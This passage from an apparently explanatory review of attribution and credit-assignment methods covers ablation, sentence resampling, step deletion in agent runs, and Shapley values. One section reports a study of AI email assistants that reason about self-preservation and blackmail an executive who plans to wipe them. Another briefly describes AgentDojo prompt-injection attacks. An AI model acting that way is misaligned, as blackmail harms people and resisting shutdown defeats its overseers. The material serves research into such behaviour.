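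Measuring only effects on the final output can also miss how a network builds its intermediate results. Mueller examined a feature in the small model Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a numbered list. An earlier analysis, which kept only components that affected the output, had found no components feeding into this feature. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he found detectors for numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Similarly, testing how an agent's step changes the next few steps may reveal a contribution that the final reward doesn't show. That contribution doesn't establish that the step deserves credit for the outcome, because an outcome can depend on an intermediate event without depending on what caused that event, as in the boulder case.

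### Zero, average or borrowed values

A network component always outputs some numbers, so removing it means choosing other numbers to put in their place. Researchers have three common choices:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average output over a set of inputs.
- **Patched ablation** borrows the output that the component produced on another input. If the experimenter picks that input at random, this is also called resample ablation.

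Zero is often an arbitrary replacement value. If a head outputs roughly 5 on every input, later components may rely on the 5 as a constant. Zeroing the head then removes that constant as well as the information in the small variations around it. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and used averages instead.

The inputs used to compute an average determine which information the test removes, much as the replacement step determined the effect of reading A in Run 2. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was repeated. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that some name was repeated, because all of them repeated one.

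An average may also be a value that the network never produces. Mueller repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, so their average is at the empty centre. A patched value is one the component did produce on another input, although it may not fit the rest of the new input. Single patches are also noisy, and McGrath and colleagues took theirs from 15 other prompts.

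*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows that the replacement can even create the appearance of a backup. Before computing its logits, a language model divides the sum of its components' outputs by a measure of the sum's size. Removing a large component can reduce that size, which increases the effect of the remaining components on the logits. In an invented example, one head adds 1 to the right answer, the other components add 3, and the size is 2, so the logit is 4/2 = 2. Without the head, the logit would be 3/2 = 1.5 if the size stayed the same. If the size falls to 1.6, the logit is 3/1.6 = 1.875, so it drops by 0.125 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has changed its output.

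The study observed this kind of repair for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could compensate. Replacing a head's output with zeros can greatly change the overall size of the activations, so the amount of repair depends on the replacement value. Deleting a long step from an agent's history could have a similar side effect, because it frees space in a limited context regardless of what the step contained.

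These percentages come from models that are now old and small, so they are no guide to how much current models compensate. Later studies have removed components in groups. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) removed attention heads from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that has 1,920 heads. The intact model's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 64.1%, and removing 128 heads made no significant difference. Removing 512 cut accuracy to 37.3% when they picked ordinary heads at random, and to 27.7% when they picked heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. If they had tested the heads one at a time, nearly all would probably have looked dispensable. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tests whether recovery from corrupted inputs depends on particular heads by making four, six or all eight heads in a layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding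 text.

Agents may well compensate more than networks do. A network never loses a layer in ordinary use, and McGrath and colleagues could only speculate about why theirs compensated so well. Agents, however, regularly encounter failed searches and missing files, and training rewards them for recovering.

### Resampling a sentence

Written reasoning is closer to an agent's run, because the model samples each sentence and then reads it when choosing the next. Bogdan and colleagues took 10 maths problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence Sᵢ, the researchers kept the preceding text and generated 100 continuations with Sᵢ in place, then another 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ instead. They define

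importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the final answer with the original sentence and A′ is the final answer after resampling. The symbol ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If only two answers are possible and the sentence raises the chance of the right one from 0.5 to 0.9, its importance is about 0.51. A sentence that lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 has the same importance, so anyone using the measure to assign credit would also have to check the direction of the effect.

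The condition on Tᵢ addresses a problem in Li and colleagues' replays, where a request for source A can reappear in different words. Bogdan and colleagues use a separate model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers and compare the lists. They keep a replacement only if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median for such pairs in their data, so the filter discards about half the replacements. When the context almost determines the next sentence, fewer than ten replacements may remain, which makes the estimate unreliable. The similarity score may also fail to reflect a changed digit, which can matter a great deal in maths.

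Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work were more important than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the right answer is 19. Its expected accuracy fell until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply.

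An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, misses the importance of sentence 13 because a decision to calculate doesn't help a model that must answer before doing the calculation. Calculations have the largest effects by that measure. They can score low under resampling even when the answer depends on them, because a model that has decided to calculate will usually do so even if one line of the calculation is resampled. Similarly, a step that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

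The same contrast appears when experimenters keep all the later text. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) replaces a span of reasoning with padding of equal length, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much the log-probability of the final answer drops. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important, while setting up an equation, which is closer to planning, was more common among the least important. The models and problems differ from Bogdan and colleagues', but the treatment of the later text is enough to explain why calculations rank so differently. When padding replaces a plan, the later text still contains the plan's consequences, whereas resampling lets the model follow a different plan.

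Khandoga and colleagues also used their scores in training, giving more weight to the spans with larger drops. On grade-school maths, this raised the final accuracy of three small models by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points over uniform credit, though only one gain was statistically significant. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points compared with uniform credit. The scores therefore seem to be informative despite redundancy. The lowest weight was half the normal one, so a calculation that the test wrongly rated unimportant still received some credit, which probably helped.

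### Removing an idea each time it returns

Even if a resampled sentence differs from the original, the model may write the same idea two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Thought Branches* with a measure called resilience. They resample from the tested sentence and find the sentence in the new continuation that most closely matches the original. If it is similar enough, they resample again from that point, and repeat this until the idea stops returning. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

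They then compute a stricter version of importance, which compares the original only with continuations where no later sentence resembles the removed one. This could make a large difference. In Run 2, replacing the reading of A with an uninformative step causes a loss of 0.16, which would rise to 0.8 if every later reading were also removed.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. From each of four models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other type. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003 even when the idea did not reappear. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. The ordinary importance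 measure had shown little difference between the types.

The self-preservation result is informative because the models chose blackmail about as often without those sentences. Macar and colleagues don't treat it as proof that self-preservation played no part, since a motive could affect the network without appearing in the text. The planning result is harder to interpret. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so some of the measured effect may come from selecting continuations that were already leading to a different action. The method can also miss a backup that serves the same function in very different words.

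The same researchers tested whether the source of an inserted sentence matters. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts, which might deter blackmail or whistleblowing. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate candidates at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. The sentences from elsewhere mostly had effects near zero on the final decision. Those generated at the insertion point had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

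The researchers also recorded how often the model carried on as if the inserted sentence weren't there:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The models ignored resampled sentences least often in the two decision-making scenarios and most often in maths. In maths, hand-written sentences also changed the plan more often than resampled ones (64.7% against 55.1%). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. An off-distribution edit therefore doesn't always understate an effect, so an experimenter can't correct for it by scaling the result up.

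Resampled sentences also tend to be more specific, which may partly explain why they have more effect. For example, "However, that's speculative" responds to the preceding sentence, while "But I'm not sure" could go almost anywhere. The researchers also tried sentences written by an AI agent that could see the probability the model assigned to each wording, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. An agent's replacement tool call would probably need the same care, since a plausible command can still be pointless in the current state of the task.

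### Dispensable steps that are not useless

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, deleted single steps from correct solutions by four reasoning models and checked whether the rest still led to the right answer. They call a step critical if deleting it makes the answer wrong. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school exercises) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

| Model | Critical steps, GSM8K | Critical steps, MATH-500 |
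| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 698 (0.0%) | 62 of 743 (8.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 38 of 1,240 (3.0%) | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11 of 248 (4.4%) | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76 of 856 (8.9%) | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) |

At most 8.9% of the steps were critical for any combination of model and benchmark, so more than 90% were individually dispensable. Most of the reasoning could still have been useful, because the effect of deleting redundant steps together is not the sum of the effects of deleting each one, as the two readings in Run 1 showed.

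Zhai and colleagues' other tests suggest that their solutions often have this structure. When they kept only the last 5% of the steps, the right answer was still recoverable every time for QwQ-32B and at least 96% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough for at least half the correct solutions. If the beginning and the end are each sufficient, deleting any single step leaves at least one of them intact. (The shortest opening they counted was one step, so some of these problems may have needed no written reasoning at all.)

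The ending is sufficient largely because it repeats what the model worked out earlier. Deleting an early calculation while keeping the conclusion shows that a reader no longer needs the calculation, but the model may have needed it to reach the conclusion. Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether the model still needs a step from whether it wrote the step in vain, and say that their measure of redundancy addresses only the first question.

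Another test used a shortcut that removes many steps at once, stopping the reasoning as soon as two consecutive steps end on the same number. On 450 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, this cut the text by 68% and lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, even though over 90% of the model's steps on this benchmark were individually dispensable. The model often restates an intermediate number before finishing the calculation, so the rule stopped it too early.

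Small effects can also accumulate without redundancy. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer openings of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A test that discarded every sentence with a small effect could miss the hint's influence altogether.

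Some steps really are idle. In one DeepSeek-R1 solution, the model found the answer in the first step and used the other 85 to rederive it and question what "log" meant. But deleting a single step can produce a score of zero either because the step is idle or because another step is also sufficient for the answer, so we can't tell from the leave-one-out percentages how much of the reasoning was wasted.

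The percentages for maths are also a poor guide to agents. A model can often rederive a missing line of algebra from the problem statement, but an agent can't rederive the contents of a file it never opened. Steps that bring in new information may therefore be critical more often. If the agent has already copied the file's contents into its notes, however, removing the step where it read the file could leave the outcome unchanged.

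## Deleting steps from recorded agent runs

TrajEvolve, Wen and colleagues' training method, labels every step of a successful run as necessary or redundant by replaying the run with actions deleted. Once all the redundant steps are removed, the remaining actions are certain to complete the task, because TrajEvolve has replayed them. But this doesn't show that the agent could have found those actions without the removed steps.

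### How a step gets its label

TrajEvolve works through a successful run from the first step to the last. For each step that it hasn't already removed, it does the following:

1. Skip the step.
2. Drop any later action that has become impossible. (ALFWorld answers an impossible action with "Nothing happens".)
3. Replay the remaining recorded actions without calling the model.
4. If the task succeeds, label the step redundant, along with the actions dropped because of it, and leave them all out of later tests. If the task fails, label the step necessary and put it back.

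In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table:

| Step | Action | Later steps that need it | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Go to drawer 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| 1 | Open drawer 1, which is empty | None | Redundant |
| 2 | Go to drawer 2 | 3 | Redundant |
| 3 | Open drawer 2, which holds a spoon | None | Redundant |
| 4 | Go to the countertop, where there is a knife | 5, 7, 9 | Necessary |
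| 5 | Take the knife | 7, 9 | Necessary |
| 6 | Go to the sink | 7 | Necessary |
| 7 | Clean the knife | None | Necessary |
| 8 | Go to the side table | 9 | Necessary |
| 9 | Put the knife on the side table | None | Necessary |

Without step 0, the agent can't open drawer 1, so step 1 is removed too. The task still succeeds, and one replay is enough to label both steps. The replay also has to check the outcome, because without step 7 every later action is still possible but the knife ends up dirty.

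### Labels that depend on the order of testing

Suppose an agent washes a knife twice in a row when either washing would have been enough. TrajEvolve tests the first washing by deleting it while the second is still in the run. The task still succeeds, so the first washing counts as redundant and stays out. Deleting the second then leaves no washing and the task fails, so the second counts as necessary. Testing the steps from last to first would reverse the labels.

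Leaving redundant steps deleted while testing the others avoids the worst mistake in Run 1, where each reading scored zero but deleting both would have ruined the answer. Exactly one washing survives, but which one depends only on the order of testing. Methods that share credit between interchangeable steps avoid this arbitrary choice.

The choice can also reward the wrong behaviour. TrajEvolve gives its bonus to the second washing, which was pointless because the first had already cleaned the knife. An exact advantage would favour the first washing.

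Testing backwards would fix this case but give the wrong answer in another, which Wen and colleagues use to show that a failure after deletion doesn't prove a step was necessary. An agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. If we delete only the return, the agent stays in the bathroom and the task fails, even though the detour was pointless. Testing forwards avoids this mistake because it removes the trip to the bathroom before testing the return. Testing backwards would test the return first and label it necessary.

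*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis et al., 2026) removes unneeded edits from coding agents' patches. It tests the edits in reverse order, so it would keep the earlier of two interchangeable edits. Human annotators following the *CodeTracer* (2026) guidelines would also keep the earlier step, because the guidelines define a step as redundant if earlier steps already had all its effects. In *CRISP* (2026), a model reads a search agent's run and marks the minimal chain of evidence. If two steps contain the same evidence, the model keeps the one that contains it more directly.

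Mathai and colleagues note that an edit may become removable only after others are removed, so they offer a version that repeats the search until no single edit can be removed. On runs by one coding agent, it produced the same patch as a single pass 96.4% of the time, so repeating the search seems to matter little for patches. But both versions test edits in the same direction, so we can't tell from this figure how often the testing order determines which duplicate is kept.

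Even repeated passes can leave useless steps in place. Suppose a task requires a lamp to end up as it started, and the agent presses its switch twice. Deleting either press makes the task fail, so both look necessary, but the agent could have skipped both. Delta debugging, an older technique that *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies to the examples in a prompt, also tries removing larger chunks. It would remove both presses if they fell into the same chunk, but like repeated passes, it guarantees only that no single remaining part can be removed.

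### Deleting a search with hindsight

In the shortened knife run, the agent goes straight to the countertop. In the original run, it didn't know where the knife was and went to the countertop only after finding no knife in two drawers. The policy might rarely produce the shortened run by itself. Calling the drawer searches "redundant" therefore means that the task didn't require them, given where the knife was, not that they were a mistake.

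Such labels can still be useful over many runs. Suppose the knife is on the countertop in 60% of tasks and in each of two drawers in 20%. Starting at the countertop is then necessary 60% of the time, and starting at a given drawer only 20%. The countertop therefore gets the highest average label, and starting there is the best policy for an agent that knows only these frequencies. If all three places were equally likely, their average labels would be equal, and no starting place would be better than the others.

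Averaging doesn't help when the agent learns from a step what to do next. Suppose an agent opens a drawer and finds a note with the four-digit code to a safe. If we replay the run without opening the drawer, the recorded action still enters the right code. Opening the drawer therefore counts as redundant in every run, although an agent that skipped it would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing the code. TrajEvolve exempts actions that only gather information, but opening a drawer also changes the environment, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

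TrajEvolve also trains the agent on shortened runs, which makes hindsight a bigger concern. The agent normally writes reasoning before each action, so a shortened run needs new reasoning to match its new history. Wen and colleagues show the model the history so far and the next action, and ask it to explain why the action is appropriate. For the knife, "knives are often on countertops" would be a fair reason, but the model has no honest reason to give for entering that particular code into the safe. The prompt doesn't include later observations, but the chosen action reveals what the agent found out later.

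*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a similar leak in a telecom support task. A model that corrects the agent's steps has access to the right answer and may mention information that should never appear in the conversation. The task then succeeds, but a separate verifier rejects the corrected step as training material because the step no longer reflects how the policy reasons.

Software runs can shrink far more than the knife run. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of recorded messages that still led to the original outcome. They found a reduced version for 87.6% of 299 successful runs, and the median run shrank from 127 messages to 4. But the agent continued by itself after the last kept action, so it could redo much of the deleted work. The 4 messages were enough for this agent to start from, but they may omit much of what it needed to do. TrajEvolve's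 replays are a stricter test because they have no model to fill in missing steps.

Failed runs need a different criterion, since a run that fails will usually still fail with fewer steps. Wang and colleagues therefore required a shortened run to fail exactly the same software tests as the original. For one run that failed 14 tests, they rejected two shortened versions that reproduced only 5 of those failures.

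TrajEvolve trains a small model on the labels from successful runs and uses it to predict labels for failed runs, which it doesn't replay. On ALFWorld, the model's predictions matched the replay labels for 95% of steps in successful runs, and a language model acting as judge agreed with 85% of its predictions for failed runs. These figures measure how well the model imitates the labels, including any distorted by hindsight. In a failed run, the first step predicted to be redundant counts as the first error, and only the steps before it earn a bonus. If the agent had searched the same drawers and then failed, the trip to drawer 1 could count as the error.

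### What the labels do in training

In a successful run, each necessary step gets a bonus of 0.5 on top of the credit that every step in the run receives. The run's reward also falls by the fraction of its steps that are redundant. Wen and colleagues give 10 points for success, so the knife run, with 4 redundant steps out of 10, earns 9.6. The method then subtracts the average reward of the group of attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation. The same labels can therefore have opposite effects in different groups:

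| The other runs in a group of eight | Credit for a necessary step in the knife run | Credit for a redundant step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three that also earn 9.6, and four failures that earn 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Three that also earn 9.6, and four with no redundant steps that earn 10 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first group, training still reinforces the drawer searches, though less than the other steps. In the second group, it discourages even picking up the knife, because after the division the training signal depends entirely on a gap of 0.4 points.

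The method worked well overall. Wen and colleagues compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and several other training methods on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs:

| Model size and benchmark | GRPO | Best competing method | TrajEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 78.1% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
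| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 58.3% | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 87.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 65.9% | 76.0% | 82.0% |

Successful ALFWorld runs also became shorter, averaging 7.9 steps compared with 11.3 under GRPO. GiGPO, a competing method that compares actions taken from the same state and deletes no steps, averaged 8.8 steps, so most of this reduction doesn't require deletion labels.

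It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the labels. When Wen and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance fell more without the edited runs than without the step bonus. The edited runs include shortened successes, but also runs where the method corrected a badly formatted action or let the agent try again from just before an error. Neither comparison replaced the labels with random ones or a simple length penalty. Such controls would show whether it matters which steps the replays single out.

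The labels are meant to produce efficient agents, and for that purpose it may not matter what caused a past success. They also take fairly little compute, since the replays need no model and a training step takes about 1.5 times as long as under GRPO. Mathai and colleagues shortened the successful patches of four coding agents by 18% to 33% on average. On a second benchmark, 327 of 330 patches still passed hidden tests that were not used in the shortening, which suggests that deletions of this kind are usually safe for the finished product too.

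Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for deletion. If each of a run's 20 steps has a 20% chance of being redundant, only about 1.2% of runs contain no redundant step, but deletion can turn any successful run into one. In their simplified model of training, the time that ordinary training needs to halve the redundancy grows exponentially with the length of the run, and adding shortened runs avoids this exponential growth. However, the model assumes that the agent makes no progress against redundancy unless its group contains a run with no redundant steps. Their own reward is already higher for a run with 10% redundant steps than for one with 40%, so the model probably exaggerates the exponential gap.

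They also checked whether training on edited runs destabilises the policy. The average KL divergence during these updates was only 0.0054 on ALFWorld and 0.0075 on WebShop, so each update changed the policy very little. But this doesn't measure how likely the policy was to produce the edited runs. Before each update, the method recalculates the probabilities of the recorded text under the current policy and measures the change from there, so the change can be small even for a run that the policy would almost never have produced. The policy's probability for each action in the edited runs would be a more direct measure.

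### Steps that only gather information

TrajEvolve labels all steps that only gather information as necessary by default, because replays can't test them. Mathai and colleagues instead discard searches and file inspections at the outset, since these can't affect the patch. That suits their purpose but would be a poor way to assign credit.

The default matters little in ALFWorld and WebShop, where most actions change the environment. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of scientific experiments, has many more observations, such as thermometer readings. For this benchmark, Wen and colleagues sorted actions by their verbs, kept all that gather information, and tested the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model then succeeded on 95.3% of familiar kinds of task, compared with 93.0% for GiGPO and 92.2% for GRPO. On new variants, the figures were 89.1%, 87.5% and 86.7%. These percentages are consistent with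 an evaluation on 128 tasks. If so, the lead over GiGPO was three tasks on the familiar kinds and two on the new variants.

These results suggest that the default does little harm, but they don't show that the observations were necessary. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that some unneeded observations are kept. In a successful run, a pointless thermometer reading gets the same bonus as an essential one. It can also reduce the penalty for other waste, because the penalty depends on the fraction of steps counted as redundant. If the agent in the knife run had also examined ten irrelevant objects, 4 of its 20 steps would be counted as redundant instead of 4 of 10, and the penalty would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

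### Rescoring the text without replaying it

Such steps can also be studied by deleting them from the recorded text and recalculating the probability of the model's next action, without rerunning anything in the environment. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the model the history one component at a time and measure how much each component raises the log-probability of the recorded action. They then remove single sentences from the most influential components and measure the drop. In one of their eight constructed cases, a financial assistant that was supposed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid off.

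A replay and a rescoring can disagree about a step and both be right. In the knife run, finding no knife in two drawers probably made the agent more likely to try the countertop, so rescoring would attribute some influence over that choice to the searches. In the replay, the searches count as redundant because the knife was on the countertop whether or not the agent searched. Rescoring can also detect the influence of a note or a thermometer reading, which a replay misses. But it measures only what made an action likely, and the action may have been a mistake. The shortened history may also be one the model would never encounter in practice, which is the problem behind the bound on deletion bias.

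Removing one component at a time has the same problem with redundancy here as in a replay, and would give both readings in Run 1 a score of zero. Revealing the history gradually would give all the credit to the reading of A, as the RUDDER-style division does.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, compared the two approaches on 1,349 recorded runs. Annotators, with help from language models, had labelled the main cause of a particular action in each run. Removing one component at a time ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of runs, and revealing the history gradually did so in 36.9%. For actions that just carried out the user's task, gradual revealing did better, with 62.1% against 37.2%. These scores measure agreement with the annotators, since nobody intervened in the runs to check the causes.

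Removing one component at a time found the annotated cause of an unsafe action 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% of the time when at least one other component came between them. A likely reason is that later messages often repeat or act on what the cause supplied, so much of its influence remains after it is deleted. The results for longer chains of causes fit this explanation. In runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, the method's top three components included 80% of the steps that carried out the unsafe action, but only 23% of the earlier steps through which the attack had spread.

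## Changing several steps together

Deleting either reading in Run 1 changes nothing because the other one remains, so the natural remedy is to delete both. If the agent then has to answer without reading anything else, its chance of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the pair has an effect of 0.8.

Joint deletion shows that the pair mattered, but a training method still has to divide the 0.8 between the two steps. In a real run, the experimenter also doesn't know which steps to delete together. A 64-step run contains 2,016 pairs. If the agent found the same fact in three places, deleting any two would leave the third, so the experimenter would have to delete all three together, and there are 41,664 possible triples.

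### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value can divide credit among steps just as it divides responsibility among players, by averaging what each one adds over every order of joining. Run 1 has only two orders:

| Order of joining | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

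For a run of n steps, the share of step i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

v(S) is the average reward when the run contains only the steps in group S, and the sum covers every group that leaves out step i. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two steps, both fractions are ½, so A's share is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4.

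Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has the following four properties. The shares add up to the total effect, interchangeable steps get equal shares, and a step that never changes the reward gets nothing. If the reward is the sum of two parts, a step's share is the sum of its shares in those parts.

A long run has too many orders to try them all, so researchers draw some at random and average the changes. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error for rewards between 0 and 1. With L random orders, the probability that any of the n shares is off by ε or more is at most 2n × exp(−Lε²/2). For 64 steps, an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,570 orders, or roughly 100,000 groups. The bound is a worst case, but it leaves out the noise in each group's measured value.

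Shah's tool reduces the error by pairing each random order with its reverse, so a step that joins early in one joins late in the other. In Run 1, a single pair gives the exact answer. The tool also remeasures a group each time it comes up, because reusing a stored value would make the shares look more certain than they are.

### Redundant steps and jointly necessary steps

Shah tested the method on a three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. In this version, a group is a set of steps held at their recorded actions while the policy resamples the others, and v is the probability of failure. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

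That total implies that a resampled step goes wrong with probability 0.3. The failure rate is then 1 with both bad steps held, 0.3 with one held, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with neither. Each bad step should get ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455, so the estimates are accurate.

Unlike in Run 1, the bad steps here aren't redundant. Resampling either one while holding the other fixed prevents the failure 70% of the time, so a test of single steps detects both. But it overcounts their effects, which add up to 1.4 when the total to be divided between them is only 0.91. In a redundant version, either bad step alone would cause failure, and both occurred. Resampling one would then have no effect, although the exact Shapley share of each would be ½ × (1 − 0.51) = 0.245. Shah's published tests don't include such a case.

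Equal shares also don't distinguish redundant steps from steps that are both necessary. Suppose the agent in Run 1 had needed both sources, so that its chance of a right answer was 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. Each reading would again get 0.4, although the agent could no longer skip either one.

Yang and colleagues compute a second quantity that separates the two, the interaction between a pair:

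v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

In Run 1, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. If the agent needs both sources, it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. For steps that help, a negative interaction means they substitute for each other, and a positive one means they need each other. With more steps, the method averages the interaction over the groups of other steps that could already be present.

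### Duplicated agents and false memories

The simplest case of redundancy in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) has three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the score at 14, so single deletion gives each agent zero credit. The Shapley value gives each agent 14/3 points.

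They then applied the idea to 50 medical questions, each answered by a team of three agents working on separate parts. Even without duplicates, single deletions ranked the agents rather differently from exact Shapley values, with a rank correlation of 0.575. When they gave every agent an identical clone, all single-deletion credit and the correlation fell to zero. This follows from the assumption that a clone covers everything the original did, so it illustrates the arithmetic more than it shows how real agents behave.

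*MeClear* studies a case closer to real use, in which agents store records of long conversations and retrieve a few of them to answer a question. Suppose two retrieved records are false, and either one alone lowers the expected score by Δ, but both together lower it no further. Yang and colleagues prove that each record has a single-deletion effect of zero and a Shapley share of −Δ/2. With r such records, each share is −Δ/r. They ask readers to conclude only that a zero effect doesn't rule out harm, not that it is evidence of harm.

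MeClear estimates the shares from 16 random orders. It removes the records with negative shares one after another, starting with the most negative, and keeps the smallest set of removals that best restores the answer. Yang and colleagues built 285 test cases with two redundant false records. Single deletions restored the right answer in 6.3% of them, and MeClear in 68.4%. With only one false record, the rates were nearly equal, at 87.2% and 89.6%. The advantage therefore appears where the theorem predicts it, though cases built to be redundant can't show how often redundancy arises in practice.

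The estimated shares are often smaller than the theorem suggests. In one case, the question was how some dogs reacted to snow. The right answer was "confused", but two false records described the dogs as excited or thrilled. Either record alone lowered the score from 1 to 0, so the theorem's model would give each a share of −0.5, but the estimates were −0.281 and −0.156.

A likely reason is that a false record can only spoil an answer that would otherwise be right. If the right answer needs one true record, a false record does damage only when it joins after the true record and before the other false one. That happens in one order out of six, so its exact share would be −1/6. With 16 random orders, the method would then miss a given false record about 5% of the time.

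### Searching for joint causes

Instead of averaging over groups, Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, search for the smallest groups that count as causes. Their system investigates accidents among teams of AI agents and robots. Every participant signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect each message should have. The investigation then has three stages:

1. **Discard preempted candidates.** A message stays under consideration only if a chain of citations connects it to the accident and every intended effect along the chain actually happened. If a supervisor stopped a robot before a dangerous command took effect, the command drops out here.
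2. **Find the causes and grade them.** Among the remaining messages, the system looks for causes under Halpern's modified definition. A cause made up of |X| events, with a witness of |W| facts held fixed, has the grade 1/(|X| + |W|). Each participant gets the highest grade of any cause to which it contributed.
3. **Replay.** The system removes the supposed cause and runs the incident again. If the risk doesn't fall by a set amount, it doesn't report the cause.

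The system also checks whether each participant broke a rule, to distinguish causing an accident from being at fault for it. An agent that followed its instructions may be a cause without being at fault.

Du and Chen tested this on CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents with known causes. The table gives the average error in the grades for three kinds of accident. In the "inert twin" cases, two commands look identical in the transcript, but a lock kept one from having any effect.

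| Method | Redundant commands | Inert twin | Preempted command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audita | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without the rule check | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Single deletions | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 |
| Language model reading the whole transcript | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 |

The perfect scores of zero show only that the system applies its definition of responsibility correctly, because the correct grades come from separate code but use the same definition. The Shapley value's errors arise partly because it measures something else.

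Preemption is also easy to handle here, because even single deletions give exactly the right answer. When the test removes the command that caused the accident, the supervisor's stop order stays in place, so the preempted command never takes over. In Run 2, by contrast, the agent would probably read B if A were removed.

Du and Chen also prove that searching for witnesses is unnecessary in these tests. Once the system has discarded the preempted commands, adding a command can never prevent an accident in the simulated cases. Any group that passes the test with some facts held fixed therefore also passes with none held fixed, so every smallest witness is empty. As a result, the tests don't exercise the part of Halpern's definition that identifies Suzy's throw as the cause.

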